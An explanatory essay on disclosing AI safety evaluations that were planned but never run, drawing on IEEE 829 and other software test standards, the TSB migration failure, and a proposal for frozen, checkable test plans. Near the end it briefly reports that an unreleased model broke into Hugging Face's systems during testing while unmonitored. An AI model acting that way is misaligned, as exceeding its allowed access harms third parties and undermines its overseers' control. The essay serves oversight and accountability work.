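# Reporting AI safety evaluations that were planned but not run

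## What a system card reports and what its silence can mean

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about a model, usually on the day of release. It describes the model, the safety tests run by the developer's staff and outside partners, and the reasons for releasing the model. Some developers call it a model card or a model report. No general convention requires developers to list tests they planned but did not run, so a reader who finds no mention of a test has to guess why.

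### Evaluations and the decision to release

Evaluations are tests that measure what a model can do or how it behaves. They range from automated question sets to trials with human participants. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers much of that range in its chapter on biological and chemical weapons. On a multiple-choice virology exam with images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and human experts averaged 0.221. The chapter also describes red teaming, exploratory testing in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Specialists in biological and chemical defense developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. In a tabletop exercise, five biologists with doctorates, working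 with specialists in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Anthropic also mentions uplift trials, which compare how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search, and counts them among its "high-effort forms of investigation."

Much of this testing happens while the model is still changing. Developers often test several checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at different points in training (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"). Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in the September card on the final checkpoint. But participants in the biological exercises generally worked with an earlier one that lacked the usual safeguards, because a model with safeguards tends to refuse such requests and so looks less capable than it is. Anthropic considers the earlier checkpoint representative.

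SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much results can differ between versions of a model. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, tested an early variant of this OpenAI model with one layer of safeguards switched off. The variant refused only 2.1 percent of requests on a test about evading the screening of DNA orders, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. A result applies to the version tested, and a system card can fully describe a test that nobody ran on the released model.

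Evaluations affect release decisions through a developer's safety framework, its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does at each level of danger. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The developer uses the test results to judge whether a model has reached a given level, and the level determines the safeguards. Anthropic, for example, treated Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon, and it applied the classifiers and access controls for that level. It also judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, and the company released it with stronger protections. Earlier that year, Anthropic had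 decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the jump in its capabilities, and had given it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. If such a judgment rests on an evaluation that was never run, the case for release is weaker than it appears.

The developer writes the system card and, at Anthropic, also runs most of the evaluations. Outside evaluators work quickly too. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, got updated configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model four days later. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, describes in-house and outside teams testing under intense time pressure to meet commercial schedules. A six-week trial could easily be dropped under such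 a schedule.

### From two pages to two hundred

The form began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed records of one to two pages to accompany trained models such as image classifiers. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. They were mainly concerned with whether a model worked equally well for different groups of people, and they hoped to reach engineers, policymakers, organizations choosing a product, and people whom a model's errors might hurt.

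"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also recommends disclosing gaps in testing. For the card's last section, "Caveats and Recommendations," it suggests questions such as "did the results suggest any further testing?" and "Were there any relevant groups that were not represented in the evaluation dataset?" Elsewhere in the card, writers who tested fewer factors than seemed relevant should explain why. The paper's sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, does this. It lists race, skin type, camera and lighting as factors that might affect accuracy, gives results only for gender and age, and explains that the public dataset had no labels for the rest.

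That explains a gap, which is more than many later cards do. But the questions are about groups and conditions that the data did not cover, not about tests the developer had scheduled and then dropped. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's usefulness depends on its writer's honesty, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones.

*AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, found that developers published model cards voluntarily, often citing the 2019 proposal for them, and that the contents varied widely. For example, Meta broke down the training data of its first LLaMA model by source, but for Llama 2 it offered little more than the phrase "new mix of data from publicly available sources." The agency complained that such differences make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation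 from unknowns." This complaint was largely about training data, but it applies at least as well to missing tests. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues still found no widely used standard for documenting evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Their own checklist deals mainly with how to describe an evaluation that already appears in a report, including details such as the number of questions and the exact model version, so it mostly misses tests that the developer left out altogether.

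Meanwhile, system cards have grown longer. Anthropic's September 2026 card runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including cybersecurity and model welfare. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words, and the system cards averaged roughly 30,700 words each. Some developers reported dozens of quantitative tests and others a handful. The extra length has not made omissions easier to spot, and may well have made them harder to spot. Mowshowitz, one of the few people who review these documents from end to end, explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that after so many cards it makes sense to concentrate on what is new. A reader who does that can overlook a test that was dropped without mention since the previous card.

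A system card can also change after release, so a test missing at first may be added weeks later. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in September 2026, correcting scores on a health benchmark it had misconfigured and adding results from updated alignment evaluations.

### Four ways for a test to be missing

In an invented example, a developer called Larkmoor releases a model in October. The biology chapter of its system card reports a virology question set and a round of expert red teaming, and concludes that the model gives beginners too little help to require stricter safeguards. The card doesn't mention a laboratory trial in which sixty volunteers with no laboratory training would have tried to grow and purify a harmless virus over six weeks, half of them with the model and half with only internet search. That trial would have tested Larkmoor's conclusion about beginners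 far more directly than a question set can.

Perhaps Larkmoor planned the trial but never ran it. The safety team scheduled it in the spring and booked a teaching laboratory for August. The checkpoint arrived late, the laboratory gave the slot to someone else, and management kept the release date. Nobody inside or outside the company knows what the volunteers would have managed. The sensible response is to run the trial now and treat the question as open until the result is in, possibly with stricter safeguards in the meantime.

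Larkmoor may instead have run the trial and withheld the result. In this case, eleven of the thirty volunteers with the model finished the task, compared with four of the thirty without it. Disclosure is then more urgent than a second trial, because the company already has evidence that other people need to see. Whether the public should see all of it is a separate question. McCaslin and colleagues accept that some details of a dangerous-capability test could help malicious users. They recommend that the developer give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. Larkmoor could have done this. Without such a statement, the card reads the same whether a company withheld a result out of caution or embarrassment.

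Larkmoor's scientists may instead have judged the trial unnecessary. Suppose the October model is a smaller version of one that went through the same trial in March, and it scored lower on every biology test. Repeating the trial would take six weeks and probably change nothing. An outsider needs to see the scientists' argument to check whether the two models are comparable and whether lower test scores imply less practical help.

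Developers sometimes explain why they drop an evaluation. OpenAI named two older tests of prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and said it had retired them because recent models had saturated them. Anthropic said in advance that it would drop an evaluation on evading DNA screening because the scores may not show whether the designs would work biologically. Readers can disagree with either decision because the developer identified the test and gave a reason.

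Anthropic's treatment of uplift trials is less clear. The company says it may omit these trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the trials are unlikely to change the risk assessment, but it does not say which models this policy has applied to. Anthropic presents Mythos 5.1 as a frontier model, so the exemption should not cover it, and the card's list of biological tests includes an item headed "Expert red teaming and uplift trials." Yet the section on human-run tests contains only expert ratings and the tabletop exercise, with no comparison between people who had the model and people who did not. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic uses the heading loosely, for panels of people who rate uplift on a scale, but readers cannot tell whether a controlled trial took place.

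It is also possible that nobody at Larkmoor thought of the trial. The staff may have seen biological danger as a matter of what a model knows, and never considered that it might coach a beginner through bench work. In that case the company would not have delayed the trial or withheld a result, and it would have no reasons to give if asked. The remedy is to use outside experts and open-ended red teaming to bring in other ideas about what could go wrong. New tests keep appearing, and Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, found several that were unfamiliar even to someone who follows the subject. In one of them, OpenAI measures whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology, because scientific creativity could lead to harms that are hard to anticipate. Few readers would notice that a test like that was missing before somebody had devised it.

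In all four cases, the reader sees the same October card with no mention of the trial. An outsider who surveys published cards can count such omissions without learning what caused them, and a wrong guess can lead to bad decisions. A regulator who suspects concealment may demand a result that does not exist. One who assumes that the company ran out of time may order a new trial when a finished one has gone unpublished. A customer who trusts that the experts saw no need for the trial may be relying on experts who never considered the question. Mixed cases are also fairly common. Larkmoor might have run the trial only on an early checkpoint, for example, or stopped it after two weeks.

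Larkmoor's own files could confirm or rule out three of the four explanations, because each would have left a schedule, a set of results or a memo. Software testers already have a convention for reporting such cases in IEEE 829, a standard under which a test report names the planned tests that nobody ran and gives the reason. The fourth explanation, that no one thought of the test, would leave no record, so a developer that never writes down its plans can pass off an abandoned test as one it never thought of.

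## What software test standards require about tests not executed

IEEE 829, a standard for software test documents from the engineering association IEEE (2008), lets testers use the plan, progress reports and the final report to account for a test that nobody ran.

In a hypothetical example, a software firm plans four tests of an appointment system before delivering it to a hospital: booking an appointment, canceling one, refusing a second booking for the same slot, and restoring the records from a backup. By the delivery date, its testers have run the first three tests, which all passed, but not the fourth, because the backup server arrived late.

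### From the plan to the final report

A test plan under IEEE 829 covers the scope, approach, resources and schedule of testing, and who does each task. Larger projects have a master test plan for the whole effort and a level test plan for each stage, such as testing single components or the complete system.

Under clause 9.2.4, on the level test plan, planners list every feature that the team will not test, along with any untested combinations of features that they know to be important, and give their reasons. Combinations matter because features that work separately can fail together. The hospital's supplier might list the printing of reminder letters, since it bought that component from another company and assumes that company tested it. IEEE uses almost the same example, and advises planners to state such assumptions in the master plan's description of scope.

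The planners write this list before testing starts, so a reader can later distinguish what the firm chose not to test (the letters) from what it planned to test but did not (the backup).

The master plan also contains a deviation policy, under clause 8.2.3.3. Anyone who wants to depart from the plan has to identify the task, give a reason and describe the effect on software quality. The plan names the people who can approve the change. Under this policy, a tester at the firm couldn't drop the backup test without telling anyone.

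During testing, the team issues interim status reports, which IEEE added to the standard in the 2008 revision. Under clause 15.2.2, the team reports which tests it had planned to run by that date but has not yet run, "and why." It also records changes to the remaining tests, including any it has decided not to run at all. In its first report, the firm might say that it has moved the restore test to Thursday because the server has not arrived. If the server still has not arrived by Thursday, the firm records a second delay in the next report. After a few such reports, the firm would struggle to claim that it had dropped the test on technical grounds from the start.

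Each stage ends with a level test report. Under clause 16.2.2, its writers indicate any variances from the test documentation, and the standard gives "test changes or tests not executed" as examples. A variance is any difference between what the team planned and what it did. The writers give the reason for each variance or group of variances, or state where to find it.

Under the same clause, the writers judge how comprehensive the testing was against criteria in the level test plan. Suppose the firm planned to test all four functions but tested only three, and all three passed. The pass rate would be 100 percent, but coverage, the share of the listed functions that were tested, would be 75 percent. A report that gave only the pass rate would be accurate, but the hospital would not know that one function was untested. Calculating coverage requires the total of four from the plan.

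A project with a master plan also ends with a master test report, whose summary of activities should correspond to the activities in the plan. Under clause 17.2.2, the writers explain their verdict of pass, fail or conditional pass. A conditional pass either restricts how people may use the software or depends on fixing a specified set of anomalies (departures from expected behavior). For example, the hospital might switch on the new system in one clinic and keep a printed copy of each day's appointments until the restore test has passed. IEEE's definition of a conditional pass doesn't mention unrun tests, but restricting use suits these cases well because it limits the harm from any problems the tests would have found.

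These clauses would have helped a reader of the system card from Larkmoor, the invented AI developer that left out a six-week laboratory trial. If the company ran out of time, the trial would appear as a variance, with the reason. If its scientists decided at the outset that a smaller model didn't need the trial, it would appear among the features not to be tested, with their argument. If the company ran the trial and withheld the result, the test log, a chronological record of what testers did, would contain an entry with no matching result in the final report, but only someone with access to the log could discover this.

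### Integrity levels

Writing all these documents takes time, and for some software a failure hardly matters. IEEE therefore scales the work by integrity level, a rating of how important the software is to the people who depend on it. Its example scheme has four levels, based on the consequences of failure and whether anyone could mitigate them.

| Level | Consequences of failure | Documents in the example scheme |
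|---|---|---|
| 4, catastrophic | Grave, such as loss of life, with no mitigation possible | All ten types |
| 3, critical | Serious, such as permanent injury, with at least partial mitigation possible | All ten types |
| 2, marginal | Minor, with complete mitigation possible | Eight: no master test plan or master test report |
| 1, negligible | Negligible, with no mitigation needed | Seven: no interim status report either |

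At every level, a team must write the level test report, which includes a list of tests not executed. At level 1 the team can skip the running account of delays. At levels 1 and 2 it does not write a master report, but the level report still ends with a recommendation on whether the software is fit for use and under what circumstances. Levels 3 and 4 require the same types of document but differ in how intensively the team tests and how formally it records the work.

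An annex to the standard gives a second scheme that combines consequence with likelihood. A marginal failure is level 3 if it is likely and level 1 if it is unlikely, while a catastrophic failure is level 4 if it is likely and still level 3 if it is unlikely. If Larkmoor thought its model was unlikely to help a beginner grow a dangerous virus, Larkmoor would still be at level 3 and would need the full set of documents.

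IEEE requires the buyer, the supplier, the developer and any independent authority involved, such as a regulator, to agree on the level or agree to do without levels. An AI developer, by contrast, writes its own safety framework and judges for itself which level its model has reached.

### What later and military standards add

IEEE published earlier editions of the standard in 1983 and 1998 and now lists the 2008 edition as superseded. The replacement is ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a series that IEEE issues jointly with two international standards bodies. The part on test documentation, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), is in its second edition.

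The new series still accounts for unrun tests, but under different names. The final report is now a "test completion report," with headings for "Deviations from planned testing" and "Factors that blocked progress." The interim report has headings for progress against the plan and for factors blocking that progress. In the hospital case, the missing restore test is the deviation and the late server is the blocking factor.

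The completion report also has a heading for residual risks, meaning the risks that remain after testing. The outline of the older level test report had no such heading, and estimating the risk of failure was optional. The new heading is an improvement for whoever decides on release. The entry "Restore test not executed" records only that the testers did not run a test. The residual risk is that the hospital could lose every appointment if its main server fails, and a hospital manager needs to know that before agreeing to switch the system on.

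The US Department of Defense had already gone further in one respect with *MIL-STD-498* (1994), which merged two earlier standards and covered both weapon systems and automated information systems. Contractors reported tests in a fixed format, the *Software Test Report (STR)* (1994), which was meant to let the buyer assess both the testing and its results. They gave each test case a completion status, such as "all results as expected" or "deviations required." They also described and explained any deviations and assessed their "impact on the validity of the test case."

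The assessment of validity is most useful for a test that someone ran badly or only in part. Suppose the hospital's supplier had restored 200 appointments on a borrowed laptop, while the live system would hold 400,000. The restore test ran and passed, so it would not appear in a list of tests not executed. Anyone assessing its validity, though, would have to admit that the result is weak evidence about restoring the full records overnight. The same applies if Larkmoor ran its laboratory trial on an early checkpoint, or stopped it after two weeks. If a test never ran, there is no result to assess, and the writer has to work out which of the report's conclusions are no longer supported.

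Contractors also had to assess how the test environment might differ from the one where people would use the software, and how the difference affected the results. Anthropic made this kind of judgment when it called an earlier checkpoint representative of the model it released. The military format gives such judgments their own numbered paragraph in every report, so readers know where to find them.

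Under the military format, if a contract drops a standard paragraph, the contractor keeps its number and title and writes beneath them, "This paragraph has been tailored out." System cards have no equivalent, so when a developer drops a section that appeared in its previous card, only a reader who compares the two cards will notice. Document Center's *DI-IPSC-81440 Software Test Report (STR)* lists a revised version of the format as current, last validated in September 2021.

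### Counting tests by machine

Programmers can automate the simplest part of this accounting. The Test Anything Protocol is a plain-text format for test results that began with the Perl programming language in the 1980s. A test program prints a plan line with the number of tests, then one line for each result. A second program, called a harness, compares the results with the plan.

If the hospital's supplier had automated its four tests and the program stopped after the third, the output would look like this:

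```
1..4
ok 1 - book an appointment
ok 2 - cancel an appointment
ok 3 - refuse a double booking
```

The first line lists tests 1 to 4. The three tests that ran all passed, but the harness reports an error because one planned test did not run. Nobody at the firm has to notice the gap or decide to disclose it. This check mainly catches accidents, such as a program that crashes halfway through and would otherwise seem to have passed everything.

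Testers who know in advance that the restore test can't run have another option. They can have the program print a fourth line:

```
ok 4 - restore from backup # SKIP server not delivered
```

The harness now finds four results for four planned tests, and the run succeeds. The output includes the reason for the skip, but a manager who looks only at the overall verdict will see a success, even though nobody has restored anything. Treating a skipped test as a success is sensible in everyday programming, where a test may not apply to a particular computer. A release decision needs more caution, and someone should count skipped tests separately from passed ones.

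The protocol also lets a program print its plan line last, after counting the tests it has run. A plan line printed last shows that the program reached its end, but not whether a programmer deleted a test before the run. A plan line at the top doesn't show the deletion either if the programmer also changed the 4 to a 3. The harness checks the results only against the plan it receives, so a person still has to check that plan against the original.

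### What the standards leave open

None of these standards requires a company to publish anything. IEEE wrote its standard for suppliers, buyers, developers, testers and managers, and expected some interest from auditors and people involved in lawsuits. The master plan specifies who receives each report, and the military format is meant for the software's buyer. A hospital buying software can require such a report in its contract, but its patients have no contract with the supplier. Most readers of a system card likewise have no contract with the developer, so a developer that listed its unrun tests there would be doing more than these standards require.

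The standards don't specify how much testing is enough. IEEE recommends minimum tasks for each integrity level, such as writing a system test plan and carrying out system tests, but it doesn't set how many tests a team needs or how hard they should be. Each project defines for itself what counts as "a reasonable body of evidence." A firm that planned one trivial test and ran it would have no variances to report and would meet all its own criteria. Similarly, an AI developer could plan and run a single easy question set and have no unrun evaluations to report.

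The obligations are also less strict than the individual clauses suggest. Use of the IEEE standard is voluntary, and the word "shall" marks only what a team must do to claim conformance. A conforming team must "address" every topic in the standard, which means deciding whether to include it. The team can leave out its variances if it documents the decision and the reasons in its highest-level test document and all designated stakeholders sign off. Teams that use exploratory testing or agile methods, which favor short cycles and little paperwork, may need only a general plan and anomaly reports. The 2021 standard also allows tailored conformance. ISO and IEC have since applied the series to AI in a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2. Some professional testers object to the whole approach as paperwork that takes time away from testing.

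Strictly, then, a conforming team must either list the tests it did not run or leave a signed record of its decision not to list them, and an investigator could start from either document.

### TSB's untested data centers

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved to a new computer platform after its testers left out a test that would probably have prevented part of the trouble that followed. TSB had been using the systems of its former owner, Lloyds. Its new owner, the Spanish bank Sabadell, had its subsidiary SABIS build a replacement with two data centers. TSB transferred the records of all five million customers over the weekend of April 20 to 22.

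Two million of those customers were then locked out of their accounts, according to Williams (2019), *TSB board 'lacked common sense' in lead-up to IT meltdown*. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which explains why it fined the bank, reports that customers who couldn't bank online turned to the telephone lines and branches, which also had faults and couldn't cope. TSB did not return to normal business until December 10. In just under a year it received 225,492 complaints about the migration and paid about £32.7 million in redress.

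An important cause was that engineers had configured certain areas of the two data centers inconsistently, although the centers should have been identical (TSB, 2019). Nobody found this before the migration because SABIS and TSB had tested performance, such as how many people could log in at once, at only one center. The bank was already using the other for live services. Tech Monitor quotes the law firm Slaughter and May, which investigated for TSB's board, as concluding that testing only one center made it "impossible to identify these issues before Go Live." The FCA found that a test with both centers working at once (an active-active configuration) would probably have revealed the problem.

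TSB called in IBM, whose initial report of April 29 noted within days that active-active test environments were lacking, according to Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*. A test result from one of two supposedly identical data centers applies to the other only if the two match, and someone has to check that they do. The same is true of checkpoints of an AI model.

SABIS recommended testing a single center to avoid interrupting TSB's cash machines, according to FStech's *TSB publishes damning IT migration review*. That was a respectable reason for leaving the test out, but the FCA criticized how TSB handled the decision. Around the end of February 2018, TSB reduced the scope of the test without taking the change to the committee that should have considered it. The bank treated the matter as purely technical and thought only about the disruption the test might cause. It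 did not identify or report the risks of skipping the test, so it never considered how to reduce them.

The board appears not to have known. *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (Scottish Financial Review, 2019) quotes the bank's former chief executive as responding that, if the findings were right, SABIS had taken a gamble and the decision "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board." He had his own reputation to defend, but his account fits the regulator's finding that nobody reported the risks. The board did receive much evidence about the tests that had taken place, and all of it suggested readiness. TSB lists nine successful dress rehearsals and transition events, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and assurances from executives and suppliers.

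A variance entry of the kind in IEEE 829 would have recorded, in a few lines, that the team had not run the active-active performance test because it wanted to protect the cash machines. Under the deviation policy, the entry would also have explained the effect on quality, that differences between the two centers could go unnoticed until customers arrived, and named someone with authority to accept that risk. With this information, the board could have asked for a test at a quiet hour or moved customers across in smaller groups.

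The missing test doesn't explain everything that went wrong at TSB, which also had problems with coding and capacity. Slaughter and May counted 4,424 defects still open when the system went live, a figure the bank disputes. Tech Monitor reports that when internet banking failed to reach its target load in performance tests, the bank lowered the target. Under IEEE 829 that would be a variance too, since the plan contains the criteria for passing. According to the Bank of England, the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank's supervisory arm, fined it £18.9 million. The FCA's penalty covered failings in planning, risk management and outsourcing as well as testing.

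A list of missing tests might not have stopped the migration either. Shortly before it, SABIS gave TSB a letter about its readiness, supported by confirmations from its critical suppliers. The FCA found that all but one of these documents contained caveats about unfinished tasks or tests. TSB kept talking to the companies but did not ask SABIS for an updated confirmation, and it migrated on the planned weekend.

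## Fixing the list of planned evaluations before testing begins

A developer can report an evaluation as missing only if someone wrote it down before testing began. Under IEEE 829, a software firm starts from a test plan. An AI developer such as Larkmoor could assemble its plan from its safety framework, its agreements with outside evaluators, its internal test schedule and the evaluations in its previous system card. Evaluations listed in a published framework are the hardest to drop quietly, and those from the previous card are the easiest because the developer never promised to repeat them.

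### Safety frameworks as test plans

A framework binds its developer fairly firmly because the developer has published it and said who may change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes, the board approves them, and the company publishes a log of them. The policy is still voluntary, and both Anthropic and OpenAI address legal requirements in separate documents.

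Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, sets out four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic names no particular evaluation for any of them, explaining that it cannot yet "give highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has crossed a threshold. Even the most numerical threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research, describes the field rather than a test score.

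Anthropic is more specific about when it will report. It commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with evaluation results for each model covered. It also promises a separate analysis whenever it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analyzed. It allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis of an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Outsiders can check whether these analyses were published, but not whether a particular test is missing from them.

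One of Anthropic's rules resembles the variance entry in IEEE 829. When a Risk Report describes safeguards, the company must either keep to that description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations." The rule does not cover evaluations. Anthropic could extend it to them easily enough, but it would first need a list of planned evaluations.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is closer to a test plan. It covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI runs automated tests on every frontier model it plans to release, and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a dangerous level. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can decide whether the model has reached that level or ask for a "deep dive," such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study.

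OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not name the tests in the suite or give the scores. Its one example is a set of biological evaluations covering five stages of making a weapon, and it refers readers to the system cards of two earlier products for details. Readers can ask whether OpenAI ran the suite on a new model, but they cannot tell from the framework whether the suite has shrunk. OpenAI also promises to publish "the scope of testing performed," which need not include the scope it had planned. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate," mainly because of how the framework handles misaligned models.

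In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" in areas such as cyberattacks. It committed to running early-warning evaluations before a model reached any of these levels, but did not list the evaluations.

A planner at OpenAI would also have to reconcile two documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to address legal requirements, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but the company had removed persuasion from that framework a year earlier. A plan based on the Preparedness Framework alone would therefore have no heading for a manipulation test.

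The headings in a safety framework can also change, so a test plan should give the version of the framework it follows. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. Anthropic has issued five versions of its policy since February 2026.

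These frameworks list dangers but not the tests for them, so Larkmoor would have to name at least one evaluation for each danger in its own framework, or record why there is none.

### Outside evaluators, schedules and earlier cards

When a developer signs an agreement with an outside evaluator, a second organization knows what the developer planned. OpenAI does not commit to outside tests for every model. It will work with third parties only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible." But once it signs an agreement with an evaluator such as SecureBio, whoever writes the plan can copy the test name, model version and delivery date from the agreement.

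The evaluator also has to be free to say that a planned test was not run. Anthropic bars external reviewers of its Risk Reports from disclosing confidential information but otherwise lets them publish what they like, including concerns about the company's conduct. Similar terms in a testing agreement would let an evaluator report that the developer canceled a test.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access. Such evaluators could compare the published plan with the internal schedule.

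The internal schedule usually has the most detail, including dates, staff and equipment, but it is also the easiest document to rewrite because few outsiders see it. Larkmoor's booking of a teaching laboratory would be better evidence of a planned trial than anything in a published framework, because people rarely book a laboratory before they have a specific plan for using it.

The previous system card is public and lists each evaluation by name, though it contains no promise about the next model. Larkmoor could carry every evaluation from that card into the new plan unless it gave a reason for dropping one. OpenAI did roughly this when it explained why it had retired two tests of prompt injection. This default takes little work and keeps tests from disappearing between cards without explanation.

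### Rewriting a vague entry

Suppose Larkmoor's plan contains this entry: "Assess biological uplift with appropriate human testing before release." The company could satisfy it by running the six-week laboratory trial or by asking two biologists to spend an afternoon with the model. In either case, nobody could show that a planned test is missing.

Here is the same entry in a form that an outsider could check:

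| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | BIO-07 |
| Danger | A beginner grows a dangerous virus with the model's help |
| Test | Volunteers without laboratory training try to grow and purify a harmless virus in six weeks, half with the model and half with only internet search |
| Model version | The release candidate, with its biological safeguards switched off |
| Number of trials | Sixty volunteers, one attempt each |
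| Result that would change the decision | If the completion rate is at least 15 percentage points higher with the model, Larkmoor adds stricter safeguards |
| Deadline | September 30 |

Using the two biologists no longer satisfies the entry. If Larkmoor tests an early checkpoint instead of the release candidate, or recruits only twenty volunteers, it has to explain the deviation.

The decision rule matters as much as the description of the test. In one version of the story, Larkmoor withheld a result in which eleven of thirty people finished in one group and four of thirty in the other. Under BIO-07, that gap of 23 percentage points would require the company to add safeguards. Under the vague entry, a manager could call the same uplift modest. With groups of thirty, chance alone could produce a gap of 15 points, so Larkmoor would be accepting some false alarms in order to miss fewer real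 effects, a choice that is much easier to make honestly before the results arrive.

The reporting checklist from McCaslin and colleagues already has most of these fields, including the results that would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, the safeguards active during the test and the number of runs. Developers fill it in after testing, but a planner can fill in nearly all of it beforehand.

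Larkmoor also has to decide how much each entry should cover. If it wrote a single entry for biology, ran four of the five tests it had in mind and dropped the laboratory trial, it could report coverage of 100 percent. With an entry for each test, coverage would be 80 percent and the missing trial would be identified. An entry for every question in a question set would give readers too much detail. A sensible rule is one entry for each test that the company could drop without dropping any other, with the entries grouped by danger so that an empty group stands out.

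A benchmark's name often doesn't identify the exact test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common format for recording AI evaluations that describes each score by a path of up to five levels. Its example is a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH," a family of mathematics tests. The full path specifies the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced questions, and accuracy as the measure. A plan that listed only "MATH" would let the developer choose an easier version later.

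Developers also modify benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures, from multiple-choice to open-ended questions for its o3 model to make the test harder and more realistic. That was an improvement, but developers could also make a test easier or less realistic, so the plan should identify the versions of both the test and the model.

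### Tests that depend on an earlier result

Larkmoor may not want to spend six weeks in a laboratory for every small update. It could make the trial conditional on BIO-02, its virology question set:

"Run BIO-07 if any checkpoint scores above 60 percent on BIO-02. If nobody has run BIO-02 by July 1, run BIO-07 anyway."

Under the second sentence, a missing screen counts as a positive one. Otherwise, Larkmoor could avoid the trial by never running the question set, because the condition would never be met.

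The threshold also has to allow for chance. Suppose BIO-02 has 100 questions and the model answers 58 percent correctly. The standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 48 to 68 percent. The model's true ability could easily be above 60 percent. A more careful entry would require the laboratory trial whenever the upper end of the interval passes 60 percent. With 100 questions, that happens at a score of 51 percent; with 400, the interval is narrower and the score has to be just over 55 percent. This rule gives Larkmoor a reason to write a longer screen, because a short one will trigger the trial more often than necessary.

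OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra is an example of conditional testing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) reported that, after several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. OpenAI then gathered more evidence and ran additional evaluations. *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, concluded that the model did meet the threshold.

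The first results rightly led to more testing. But under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group has discretion over when to request a deep dive on a model that may be near the critical level. If the group had requested no further tests, there would have been no planned test to report as missing.

There is a case for letting experts decide when to test. They may see that a high score comes from a faulty question set, in which case a fixed trigger could waste six weeks. They may also worry about a model whose scores look harmless and may not set off the trigger. Larkmoor could keep most of the benefit of this discretion by letting its experts add a test at any time but requiring them to log a reason when they waive one that the plan calls for.

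Discretion also depends on people judging the model correctly. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no monitoring was running on that model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The same misjudgment could lead a company to skip a conditional evaluation as well as monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for every model at or above a stated capability level.

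Conditional entries also need time. If a screen produces a high score one week before release, the company cannot finish a six-week trial without delaying the release. Larkmoor should run the screen on an early checkpoint, reserve the laboratory provisionally and repeat the screen on the release candidate. OpenAI took 25 days from its first announcement about Astra to its conclusion, even though it did not have to recruit volunteers or wait for a virus to grow.

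### When to freeze the list and how to change it

The best time to freeze the list is just before anyone who writes it sees a result from the new model. If Larkmoor waits until the first scores arrive, it can leave out the tests on which the model looks dangerous. If it freezes the list months earlier, at the start of training, the tests may be out of date by the time the model is ready.

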